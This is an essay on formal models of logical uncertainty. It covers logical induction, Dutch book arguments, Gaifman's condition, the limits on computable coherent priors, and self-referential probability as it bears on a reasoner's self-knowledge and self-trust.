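# Can formal models of learning logical facts account for reasoning about reasoning?

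## Uncertainty about logic, and three kinds of reasoning about reasoning

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. A mathematician can know every axiom of arithmetic and still not know whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two (the twin prime conjecture). A programmer can read every line of a program and not know what it will print. At least since 1950, philosophers and statisticians have asked how confident such people should be and how their confidence should change as they think. The best developed formal answer is logical induction. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented it in *Logical Induction* (2016) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. Their model describes a reasoner that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language and keeps revising it. Some of those sentences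 are about the reasoner's own probabilities, so the model also bears on reasoning about reasoning.

Garrabrant and colleagues start from a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone can know exactly which program the computer runs and still be unable to predict the output. The output might depend on the input, which depends on a coin toss the person did not see. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which the person has never worked out. A probability of one half seems about right in both cases, but only the question about the digit can be settled by thinking or computing, without observing anything. Somebody has to look to learn how the coin landed, and Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for revising one's beliefs. Most practical problems involve both kinds of uncertainty.

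Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the usual axioms: probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible statements is true equals the sum of their probabilities. If A implies B, then B can be true in two incompatible ways, with A or without it, so Pr(B) equals Pr(A) plus the probability that B is true without A. Hence Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that claim follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and so does "if 1+1=2, then the digit is a 7". The claim must then be at least as probable as 1+1=2, which has probability 1. If the claim is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, so the claim has probability 0. The theory therefore allows only 0 or 1, but we can't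 tell from the theory alone which is correct.

The same holds for every theorem of arithmetic, however long its shortest proof. This rests on an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience, which is that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) discusses a version in which a rational person is certain of all logical truths and is never more confident in a statement than in anything that follows from it.

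The axioms are too strict even if we read the second one narrowly, so that only the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") must have probability 1. This reading allows doubt about π, but it still conflicts with Pettigrew's example of a first-year logic student. The student has just learned truth tables and has to determine the status of Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p), which is a truth of propositional logic that a four-row table proves. Surely the student may be less than certain before drawing up the table, and may grow more certain as each row comes out true, but the axioms require certainty from the start.

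### The betting argument for omniscience

The main obstacle to dropping the requirement is an argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who treated degrees of belief as betting prices. Someone who is 60% confident in a statement regards 60 cents as a fair price, for buyer or seller, of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the person's own prices, that together lose money whatever happens. In an example from a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement on Bayesian epistemology, a person who is 51% confident in S and also 51% confident in not-S buys both tickets for $1.02 and is certain to get back exactly $1. The general theorem is that any prices that break the probability axioms allow a Dutch book. A converse, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, is that prices that obey the axioms do not allow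 one, given suitable restrictions on the bets. The argument's conclusion is that a rational person's beliefs obey the axioms.

Suppose the digit of π is even, and someone who has not computed it sells, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it is even. A bookie who has computed it buys the ticket and gains 50 cents. By de Finetti's argument, this is a sure loss for the seller, because the digit is even in every consistent description of the world, although the seller had no way to foresee the loss. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells with observing that the bookie needs only one logical fact that the other party lacks. To be safe from every such bookie, a person must be logically omniscient. In a passage that Hacking quotes, the statistician Leonard Savage finds this odd even as advice about money, because a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it even if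 the computation cost more than the prize.

The Dutch book argument has limits. A person can refuse to bet or may never meet the bookie, and she would be certain to win if the bookie took the other side of the same bets. Forced betting raises a stronger objection. Suppose someone must post odds on a statement that she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, with no idea which. Odds of 0 or 1 might happen to be right and lose her nothing, while odds of one half guarantee a loss. Yet one half may well reflect her evidence better, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues. The Dutch book argument concerns only avoiding sure losses, which here is a different aim from believing in accordance with the evidence.

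Hacking suggested in 1967 that the argument rests on the wrong set of possibilities. In it, a loss is sure if it occurs in every *logically* possible world. Pettigrew develops Hacking's idea by using the worlds that a person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or anything else. For someone who has not computed the digit, these include a world in which it is odd and the 50-cent sale turns out well, so there is no Dutch book. On this view, omniscience is still required, but only of an ideal agent with unlimited computation and storage.

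That seems right, but it permits uncertainty without specifying how much. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to earlier attempts to relax the axioms, which leave open what probability a statement should have before anyone has proved it. Logical induction instead limits which bookies count. It requires, roughly, that no betting strategy a computer can work out efficiently should make unlimited profits at limited risk.

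### Some facts from logic

A reasoner with opinions about mathematics can also have opinions about proofs and about itself, but logic sets limits on these. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference such that a machine can check whether any sequence of formulas is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has basic axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction: anything that is true of 0, and true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, is true of all numbers. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language.

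Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, states that any consistent formal theory with a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning there are statements in its language that it can neither prove nor refute. The second theorem states that no such theory can prove its own consistency. Both theorems concern provability within a particular theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against reading more into them. Any statement that one theory fails to prove is trivially provable in another that adopts it as an axiom, and mathematicians can often establish a theory's consistency using methods from outside it.

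The first theorem also implies that a logically omniscient reasoner could be unsure about some arithmetical statements. Its probabilities would be coherent, meaning that they obey the probability axioms over all sentences and give probability 1 to every theorem. Coherence allows doubt about a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. The reasoner would, however, be certain of the 87,653rd digit of π, which a finite calculation settles.

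Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number by a mechanical rule, which lets arithmetic express statements about its own formulas and proofs. For example, "There is a proof of the formula with code number n" becomes a statement about numbers. The diagonalization lemma states that, for any property A that the theory's language can express, there is a sentence D for which the theory proves that D holds if and only if D's code number has property A. *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* (Raatikainen, 2025) constructs D by substitution. The construction starts with a formula that has one blank and means roughly "the sentence obtained by putting the number ___ into the formula with that same code number has property A". It then puts this formula's own code number into the blank. The resulting sentence is about the outcome of a substitution, and that outcome is the sentence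 itself. The lemma establishes only that D and the statement about D's code number are both true or both false, not that they mean the same, so the common claim that D "says of itself" that it has the property is not strictly what the lemma shows.

If A is "not provable in this theory", D is the sentence Gödel used for the first theorem. If A were "not true", D would be true exactly when it was not true, which is a contradiction. This proves Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, meaning that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the code numbers of the true ones. Arithmetic can define provability, however. If the language can also describe a reasoner's probabilities, the same construction produces a sentence that is true if and only if the reasoner gives it a probability below one half. Any model of a reasoner with beliefs about its own beliefs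 has to handle this sentence sensibly.

### Self-knowledge, self-trust and the assessment of standards

"Reasoning about reasoning" can mean several things, which a simple arithmetic example can distinguish. Suppose a student is asked whether 1,763 is prime. She sees that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, recalls that roughly half the numbers of about that size that pass those checks are prime, and assigns a probability of one half to its being prime.

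Ask her how confident she is, and she answers "about fifty-fifty", and the bets that she would accept agree with her answer. She has self-knowledge: accurate beliefs about her own present beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues include a version of this in a list of seventeen desiderata, features that people have wanted in a good reasoner under logical uncertainty. In their version, which they trace to the logician Jaakko Hintikka, a reasoner who knows something also knows that she knows it. The 2016 paper labels it introspection, and the abridged version, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, labels it self-knowledge. Its authors are not sure that it is wholly desirable. People seem to know things without knowing that they do, and it is unclear where the requirement should stop. (Must one know that one knows that one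 knows that 1=1?)

The student also expects to have a better answer in ten minutes. Since 42 squared is 1,764, she only needs to try the primes up to 41, and ten of those remain. If she could see now what she will believe after the last division, she would adopt that belief at once. This is self-trust, the expectation that one's later beliefs on a question will be better than one's present ones. Mathematicians rely on it whenever they set a problem aside to work on tomorrow. It is much harder to achieve in formal logic. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the ambition to David Hilbert's time, when mathematicians looked for logics that could be used to justify their own methods, and note that Gödel, Kleene and Rosser showed the strong forms to be impossible for systems of formal proof. The best-known obstacle is the second incompleteness theorem, because a theory that cannot prove its own consistency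 can hardly show that everything it will go on to prove is true.

Now a classmate points out that 1,763 is one less than 42 squared, and so equals 41 × 43. Apart from 3, no number that is one less than a square is prime. Was the student wrong to rely on the frequency of primes? About half of the numbers around that size that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 are prime, but practically none of the numbers one less than a square are. Which frequency should she have used? And how far should frequencies count towards a mathematical claim at all? Someone who asks these questions is assessing standards, which means judging which methods and norms of reasoning are good, including their own. Professionals face such questions too. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gap between primes, published in 2014, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture,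 and they open their paper by asking how much evidence the bound provides.

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. A student at midnight may know exactly what she believes and expect to believe something worse by two in the morning. A person may also trust her later self only because that self will have applied the same rule for longer, without ever asking whether the rule is good. This hardly matters for 1,763, where a better belief is clearly one that is closer to what the division will show. But when people disagree about what would settle a question, they also disagree about what makes one later belief better than another.

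Philosophy is often in that position. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical questions are, how philosophy answers them and when its methods can be trusted. Cath (2011), in *Metaphilosophy*, denies that the field has boundaries as clear as those of, for instance, epistemology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphilosophy* divides the field's questions into what philosophy is, what its point is and how one should do it. Some of these questions, such as whether philosophy should make people happier, have little to do with standards of reasoning. But many concern those standards, including which methods and kinds of evidence suit philosophy, what sort of knowledge it can attain and how to understand its disagreements. The recent work that Cath surveys is mostly about method.

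A typical dispute concerns the method of cases, in which philosophers test a theory against their intuitive judgments about particular, often imaginary, situations. George Bealer defends such intuitions as evidence. Jaakko Hintikka objected that philosophers who appeal to them have offered no theoretical justification for doing so. Even if a philosopher reported her own intuitions without error and was confident that another year of reflection would improve her views, the dispute would remain, because it is about whether that kind of reflection deserves such confidence. If Timothy Williamson is right that the philosophy of philosophy is simply more philosophy, there is a further complication, because philosophers are then using the same methods they are examining.

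Garrabrant and colleagues claim that logical induction satisfies the first twelve of their seventeen desiderata, including self-knowledge and self-trust, though they grant that there is room to disagree about how well. None of the seventeen requires the reasoner to judge whether a standard of reasoning is a good one, but drawing up the list did require that judgment. Garrabrant and colleagues say it was unclear what would count as a solution to the problem of logical uncertainty, and that a common tactic in such cases is to collect intuitively desirable features and examine them for conflicts. This assessment of standards took place outside the model. Of the three kinds of reasoning about reasoning, do the formal models capture only self-knowledge and self-trust, or also some part of the assessment of standards?

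## Probabilities for mathematical statements and the limits on computing them

A reasoner needs mathematical beliefs, including probabilities for unproved statements, before it can have beliefs about them. The earliest proposals relaxed the probability axioms for people with limited powers. The statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that satisfying both coherence and Bayes' theorem requires logical omniscience. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, he also proposed a weaker kind of coherence for limited reasoners.

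In Hacking's 1967 version, the rule that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B applies only to implications that a person has recognised. Suppose the student who wonders about 1,763 is 90% sure that it is one less than a square and 50% sure that it is composite. She hasn't noticed that the first claim implies the second, so her probabilities don't break Hacking's rule. Once a classmate points out the implication, she has to raise the second probability to 90%, lower the first to 50%, or move both to somewhere in between. Here she should obviously become surer that the number is composite, but sometimes people become less sure of the first claim instead. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a post on how reasoners should update on proofs, gives the example of the axiom of choice in set theory. The axiom implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble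 them into two balls of the original size, and learning this may make someone trust the axiom less. Hacking's rule allows either response. It also allows a person to assign any probability to an implication they have not yet recognised.

Daniel Garber reached the same problem in 1983 from the philosophy of science. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. Because they were already certain of the anomaly, under Bayes' theorem it could not raise the theory's probability, yet physicists took it as strong support. Garber answered that Einstein had learned a logical fact, that the theory (T) entails the anomaly (E). He treated "T entails E" as a new basic sentence that can have any probability, and required only that someone who is certain of T and of "T entails E" is also certain of E. His reasoner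 still knows all of propositional logic, so his proposal does not help with Pettigrew's student and Peirce's law. Eells objected that after 1915 the entailment was already known too, yet Mercury's orbit was still evidence for relativity. Garber's requirement also takes effect only when someone learns the entailment, so it does not help determine how probable "T entails E" was in 1914.

In 2004, Haim Gaifman instead restricted the range of sentences. His reasoner assigns probabilities to a limited stock of sentences, and these probabilities need to be coherent only relative to the deductions available within that stock. Pettigrew's reasoner learns logic by ruling out more worlds. Neither proposal determines how much weight the remaining possibilities should have. All of these philosophers can permit a probability of one tenth for the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9, but most would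 also have to permit near-certainty. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that we would be suspicious of anyone who was nearly certain of this without a reason.

Proofs can mislead a reasoner, so they may not correct a bad choice of starting probabilities. Suppose a reasoner gives A and B probability 1/2 each and treats them as independent. Someone then proves that A implies B. Conditioning on this rules out A without B, which had probability 1/4. A and B together had probability 1/4 out of the remaining 3/4, so A falls to 1/3 and B rises to 2/3. Proving a second such consequence of A lowers it to 1/5, and proving ten in total lowers it to 1/1025. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses this effect to argue that someone who chooses which proofs to show such a reasoner can push a statement's probability as low as she likes, or as high, by proving that many other statements imply it. She can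 do this using only valid proofs, and there are always more to show because every statement implies every theorem.

*An Untrollable Mathematician*, a later reply, offers a remedy. It describes a reasoner who imagines that sentences are being decided one at a time by random sampling. Any undecided sentence might come up next, and so might its negation. Her probability for a sentence therefore stays between fixed bounds, whatever order the proofs arrive in, and it converges. This protects her from manipulation but does not ensure that her probabilities are sensible before the proofs arrive.

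### Coherence over arithmetic

To see how much of coherence a computable reasoner can keep, we need an exact definition. *The Two Update Problem Part 1* gives a compact one, due to Paul Christiano. For any sentences φ and ψ:

- Pr(φ) = Pr(φ and ψ) + Pr(φ and not ψ).
- Pr(φ) = 1 if φ is a logical truth, and Pr(φ) = 0 if φ is a contradiction.
- Pr(φ) = 1 if φ is an axiom of the theory in question, here Peano arithmetic.

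Christiano proved that these conditions are equivalent to having a probability distribution over models, where the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true. A model of Peano arithmetic is any collection of objects, with its own successor, addition and multiplication, that makes the axioms true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form the standard model. Non-standard models also contain objects larger than every ordinary number, and no axioms in first-order logic can exclude these models.

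Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, Peano arithmetic proves each case by calculation, so a coherent reasoner gives probability 1 to any finite number of cases together. But if Peano arithmetic does not prove the general statement, she may still give it a probability of one half. The other half of her probability then goes to non-standard models in which some non-standard number is a counterexample.

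This seems perverse if the conjecture is meant to be about ordinary numbers. Gaifman introduced a condition in 1964 that rules it out, by making a universal claim exactly as probable as the limit of its finite conjunctions:

Pr(every x has property F) = lim Pr(0 has F, and 1 has F, …, and n has F), as n grows.

Gaifman's condition helps a reasoner learn from experience, in a sense that Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) make precise in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*. A universal claim implies all its instances, so its probability after n confirmed instances is its original probability divided by the original probability of those n instances together. Suppose the claim starts at 0.2. If the probability of the first n instances together falls towards 0.2 as n grows, the reasoner's confidence in the claim rises towards 1. If it levels off at 0.4, her confidence never exceeds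 50%, however many instances she confirms. Hutter and colleagues prove that a reasoner can learn every universal hypothesis in this way if and only if she satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives a positive probability to every sentence that holds in some suitable model. A suitable model is, roughly, one in which any false generalisation fails for an object that the language can name.

### How Gaifman's condition turns probability into truth

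Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic with a language rich enough for empirical science and with probabilities that are accessible, ideally to a computing machine that learns. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, addressed the first demand by adding empirical vocabulary to the language of arithmetic. They interpret the arithmetical part in the standard natural numbers and give every truth of arithmetic probability 1. This simplification is reasonable for studying uncertainty about swans or planets, but it leaves no room for uncertainty about arithmetical statements such as Goldbach's conjecture.

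One might hope to keep Gaifman's condition and stipulate only that *theorems* have probability 1. In a preprint of June 2026, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that this makes no difference for arithmetic. (Their Theorem 3, as printed, multiplies the probabilities of incompatible statements, but the proof needs the usual sum.) The argument works up from simple sentences to complicated ones:

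1. A finite calculation settles some sentences, such as "1,763 is prime". Peano arithmetic proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so they have probability 1 or 0.
2. Now take a claim that some number has a property that we can check by calculation, such as "some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes". If it is true, a particular number has the property, Peano arithmetic proves this, and the claim has probability 1. If it is false, every instance has probability 0, and so does every finite list of alternatives ("0 has it, or 1 has it, …, or n has it"). By Gaifman's condition, the existence claim then has probability 0 as well.
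3. The negation of an existence claim is a universal claim, and its probability is 1 minus that of the existence claim. So Goldbach's conjecture has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
4. The same reasoning applies to existence claims about properties of the kind in step 3, then to their negations, and so on through every sentence of arithmetic.

The false case of step 2 needs Gaifman's condition. Without it, a false existence claim could have positive probability even though each of its instances had probability 0, because the probability could come from models in which a non-standard number satisfies the claim. The condition rules this out, so the only coherent assignment over Peano arithmetic gives probability 1 to every true statement about the standard numbers and 0 to every false one.

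No computer can produce that assignment. Every computable function is definable in arithmetic, and the assignment is not even that. If it were definable, the formula "φ has probability 1" would define the set of true sentences of arithmetic, and Tarski's theorem rules out any such formula.

Gaifman and Snir knew of this difficulty, and counted an assignment as definable if arithmetic can define its values on the empirical sentences without quantifiers, since these values fix all the rest. Mercier and colleagues reply that this gives up the purpose of the rich language, because definable probabilities then cover claims like "object 50 is a white swan" but not claims that need arithmetic to state. I think the reply is right about Putnam's project, and it is even stronger when the arithmetical statements are themselves the subject.

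### Provability in place of truth

Mercier and colleagues prove that Gaifman's condition follows automatically if every model under consideration contains only objects that the language names, as in Gaifman and Snir's framework. To drop the condition, they therefore redefine coherence in terms of proof. Every theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability 1, and if Peano arithmetic proves that two sentences are incompatible, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. This definition allows non-standard models again, and so allows some uncertainty about sentences that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor disproves.

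Arithmetic can define assignments of this kind. The simplest comes from a standard construction in logic that goes through all the sentences in order, accepting each one if it is consistent with Peano arithmetic and everything accepted so far, and otherwise accepting its negation. The result is a complete and consistent theory. The assignment gives probability 1 to the sentences in this theory and 0 to the rest.

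A computer can't carry out these instructions directly, because no program can always tell whether a sentence is consistent with the others. Instead, it can treat each sentence as consistent until it finds a contradiction, then switch to the negation and revise the later choices that depended on it. The first sentence on the list changes status at most once. After that, the second can change at most once more, and so on down the list, so every sentence eventually settles. Logicians call such an assignment limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates for each sentence that converge to the right value, although it may never be able to confirm that they have reached it. Evidence can't change probabilities of 0 and 1, so Mercier and colleagues also average several of these theories, built from different starting assumptions, to get probabilities in between.

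No program can compute a coherent assignment to arbitrary accuracy. If one could, it could go through the list of sentences and choose either each sentence or its negation, making sure that everything chosen so far has a positive probability of being true together. At least one of the two options always qualifies, and the program can find one by computing both probabilities more and more accurately until one is clearly above 0. Anything that Peano arithmetic refutes has probability 0, so the choices never conflict with the theory. The program would thus generate a complete, consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic, which is impossible by Rosser's form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

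Mercier and colleagues also exclude programs whose estimates approach the right values only from below, or only from above. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so subtracting a rising estimate for the negation from 1 gives a falling estimate for the sentence. Combined with the rising estimate for the sentence itself, this would determine its probability to any accuracy.

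### What a computable approximation can learn

These theorems leave open how good a limit-computable assignment can be. Abram Demski proposed one in 2012. As Jeremy Hahn describes it, a process repeatedly draws sentences at random, with the chance of drawing a sentence proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length, and skips any sentence that contradicts the ones already drawn or follows from them. The probability of a sentence is the chance that this process ends up labelling it true. Each run builds a consistent theory, so the average over runs is coherent. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes Demski's original as computably approximable and presents a variant that samples programs instead of sentences.

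Hutter and colleagues construct their prior differently. They list all the sentences that have a suitable model and choose one such model for each. The model for the i-th sentence gets a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. Every sentence on the list gets positive probability, and because all the models are suitable, Gaifman's condition holds too. A reasoner using this prior can therefore learn universal hypotheses from their instances. But no algorithm can decide which sentences belong on the list.

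The two priors assign different probabilities to an unprovable truth. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but Peano arithmetic can't prove it. The conjecture's negation is then consistent with the axioms of arithmetic, so Demski's process, started from those axioms, might draw the negation first. The conjecture's probability therefore stays below 1, even though every instance has probability 1. Given the same axioms, a prior that satisfies Gaifman's condition would assign the conjecture probability 1.

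Goldbach's conjecture attributes a checkable property to every number. Statements like the twin prime conjecture instead claim that for every number there is another that stands in some checkable relation to it (here, a larger number that begins a pair of primes differing by two). Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that if a limit-computable assignment (one that a computable process converges to) has some plausible coherence properties and is certain of every true Goldbach-type statement, it must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some true statements of the twin-prime type. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the result.

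A short argument explains the result. The negation of a twin-prime-type statement claims that some number has a Goldbach-type property. If the negation is true, the reasoner becomes certain that a particular number has the property, and so, by coherence, becomes certain of the negation. Suppose that no true twin-prime-type statement ended up with a probability below, say, 1%. Then every false negation would end up at 99% or less, while every true one would go to 100%. A program could track the estimates and output "true" whenever one was above 99.5%, and in the limit it would be right about every negation. But computability theory shows that no program can do this, even if it may revise each answer any finite number of times. The same argument works for any threshold in place of 1%.

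The result applies to some statements of the same form as the twin prime conjecture, but does not identify the conjecture as one of them. Still, it shows that the trouble with Gaifman's condition remains under a much weaker requirement. A computable process that becomes convinced of Goldbach-type truths will disbelieve some other truths. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski for the claim that the prior of Hutter and colleagues has no computable approximation.

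### Incoherent every day, coherent in the limit

These theorems don't rule out a computable reasoner whose probabilities are coherent only in the limit. A program can compute the probabilities she has on each day. They break the axioms somewhere, as they must, but the probability of each sentence converges, and the limits are coherent. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) credits Demski with the proposal to study algorithms of this kind.

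Convergence to coherence is a weak requirement on its own. *Inductive Coherence* points out that an algorithm could give a theorem any probability until it found the proof, and probability 1 from then on. Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar example about a program that takes a number and outputs a number. A reasoner could be 100% sure that the output for 7 is 0, and also 100% sure that it is 1, until she runs the program. Her beliefs would still be coherent in the limit. Hacking left the same gap in 1967, and requiring coherence only in the limit does not close it.

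Mercier and colleagues end with the same problem. They do not know how to define a computable probability function that in some sense learns logically. A function that ignored all inferential relations between sentences would be easy to compute, but there would be little point in using a logical language for it. They want a function that respects some of these relations but not all, and suggest probabilities over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that need not be consistent. The reasoner would not have to know every theorem, but if she had learned A and that A implies B, she would be certain of B. This resembles Garber's requirement, which also applies only after the reasoner has learned the implication.

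Logical induction, which their paper does not discuss, could be the middle ground. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm computes new probabilities every day, and these converge to coherent limits. It extends Demski's proposal by bounding the profits from betting against the reasoner, which constrains her probabilities even before a proof is available. Bettors could easily profit from someone who was certain of two incompatible outputs for program after program. So the reasoner has to learn patterns among statements that she can't yet prove, including that late digits of π are 7 about a tenth of the time.

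Mercier and colleagues were looking for one computable function that respects logical structure. A logical inductor is instead a sequence of functions, one for each day, that no efficient betting strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. None of these functions is fully coherent. The inductor's limit beliefs, meaning the probabilities to which its daily ones converge, are coherent and limit-computable, so they can't satisfy Gaifman's condition. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable in the theory the reasoner learns from, she will come to believe every instance but never become certain of the conjecture itself. Mercier and colleagues also regard an assignment that is computable only in the limit as useless to finite beings, since the estimates at any finite stage may be far off. That objection applies to a logical inductor's limit beliefs, so the inductor's value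 to a finite reasoner has to come from the probabilities it assigns at finite stages.

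## Beliefs about one's own beliefs, and sentences that refer to them

Let L be the sentence, supplied by the diagonalization lemma, that is true if and only if the reasoner gives it a probability below one half. Suppose she is coherent. She is then certain that L is equivalent to "Pr(L) < 1/2", because the equivalence is a theorem. Suppose she also has exact self-knowledge: whenever her probability for a sentence is below one half, she is certain that it is, and whenever it is one half or more, she is certain of that. Then no probability for L will do:

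- If Pr(L) < 1/2, she is certain that Pr(L) < 1/2. That is equivalent to L, so she is certain of L, and Pr(L) = 1.
- If Pr(L) ≥ 1/2, she is certain that Pr(L) ≥ 1/2. That is equivalent to the negation of L, so Pr(L) = 0.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a contradiction from much less self-knowledge, namely the principle that a reasoner who is certain of something is certain that she is certain of it. The proof uses a sentence M that is true if and only if she is not certain of it. If she were certain of M, she would be certain that she was, and so certain that M was false, which is incoherent. Hence she is not certain of M, which makes M true. This reasoning proves M, so if she is certain of whatever her principles prove, she is certain of M after all. The argument only works if the principle about certainty is one that she reasons from herself, so it does not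 rule out that the principle is true of her without her reasoning from it.

Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, considers two ways to ban such sentences. One is a hierarchy of languages, each of which can describe only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it. The other treats "the probability that … is at least 1/2" as an operator like "not", which attaches to a sentence but can't be used to generalise about sentences. Neither approach can easily express "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure about something", which generalises over everything Billy might believe. Self-reference can also arise by accident. Suppose a candidate named Smith announces that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister will say today. If Smith wins, he was talking about his own announcement. A ban is even harder for a reasoner that is a computer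 program, because arithmetic can describe every program, including the one that computes its probabilities.

### Accuracy against coherence

In 2013 Michael Caie used sentences like L to argue against the requirement that rational beliefs be coherent. One common measure of inaccuracy adds up, over all statements, the squared difference between the person's probability and the truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Someone who gives L and its negation one half each makes L false, because her probability for L is not below one half. Her inaccuracy is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and every other coherent pair does worse. With 0.3 for L and 0.7 for its negation, L is true and her inaccuracy is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. But if she keeps one half for L and raises the negation to 1, her inaccuracy falls to 0.25. These probabilities add up to 1.5 instead of 1, so the most accurate beliefs available to her are incoherent.

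According to Campbell-Moore, Caie holds that the other standard arguments for coherence also need changing once such sentences are allowed, and that the changed versions no longer support coherence. In the Dutch book argument, for example, a bookie who can see exactly what probability someone gives L knows whether L is true and can win a bet on it whatever the probability is, so coherence gives no protection against him.

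The argument from calibration has a similar problem. A person is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the statements to which she gives probability 0.3 are true. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, discusses van Fraassen's account, which requires that one could add statements to a rational person's stock so that her probabilities match the frequencies of truth. If she gives L probability 0.3, then L and every relevantly similar sentence to which she gives 0.3 are true, so adding more of them doesn't bring the frequency down to 0.3. If she gives L one half or more, L and the similar sentences are all false, so the frequency again fails to match. She is therefore irrational on van Fraassen's account whatever probability she gives L, which Caie finds unwelcome.

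One reply is that she should not get credit for accuracy she helped create. When she sets her probability for L at one half and becomes certain of L's negation, she partly makes the negation true, yet her accuracy score improves as if she had discovered it. This objection is fair for most beliefs, because the facts they concern don't depend on what anyone thinks. It is less convincing for L, because whether L is true depends on what she believes.

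Others reject exact self-knowledge. *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* argues that even someone who is badly wrong about her own beliefs can avoid a sure loss if she follows a suitable rule linking her beliefs to her beliefs about them. Its example is implicit bias. A person may be unsure whether she holds a biased belief, and may manage its effects better by allowing for that possibility. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues instead that a rational person should suspend judgment about sentences like L.

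### Believing oneself reliably wrong

A person can get into much the same difficulty without any formal logic, by learning that her own judgment is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* observes that doubting someone else's competence is not logically odd, but a person who doubts her own must use the judgment she is doubting.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish news that a faculty is unreliable from news that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to get things wrong. If a student learns that her hunches about which numbers are prime are no better than coin tosses, she can stop relying on them. If she learns that they are wrong nine times in ten, she can do better by believing the opposite. But if the news is about her final opinion, after she has made every such correction, reversing that opinion just produces another final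 opinion, which the news also covers.

Someone is an anti-expert about a statement S if she gives S a probability below one half when it is true and at least one half when it is false. If she knows exactly what probability she gives S, her probability for being an anti-expert can never exceed one half. For example, if she gives S 0.3, she is an anti-expert exactly when S is true, so she should also give 0.3 to being an anti-expert. If she gives S 0.8, she is an anti-expert exactly when S is false, so she should give 0.2 to being one. Egan and Elga prove bounds on how mistaken one can reasonably think oneself, and argue that it is never rational to believe oneself an anti-expert. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, denies this for "agents like us" and describes cases in which believing they are anti-experts makes real people more rational.

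Egan and Elga's conclusion is plausible when the evidence of anti-expertise is empirical, because one can doubt the evidence. But "She is an anti-expert about L" is equivalent to a theorem, that L is true if and only if she gives it a probability below one half. Coherence requires her to give this theorem probability 1, while exact self-knowledge allows her to give it at most one half. She can't satisfy both requirements, and the three formal treatments below differ in what they give up.

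### Certainty up to an open interval

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász kept coherence and slightly weakened self-knowledge. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because their probability function can do some of the work of the truth predicate that Tarski ruled out. Their probabilistic reflection principle requires, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

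if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

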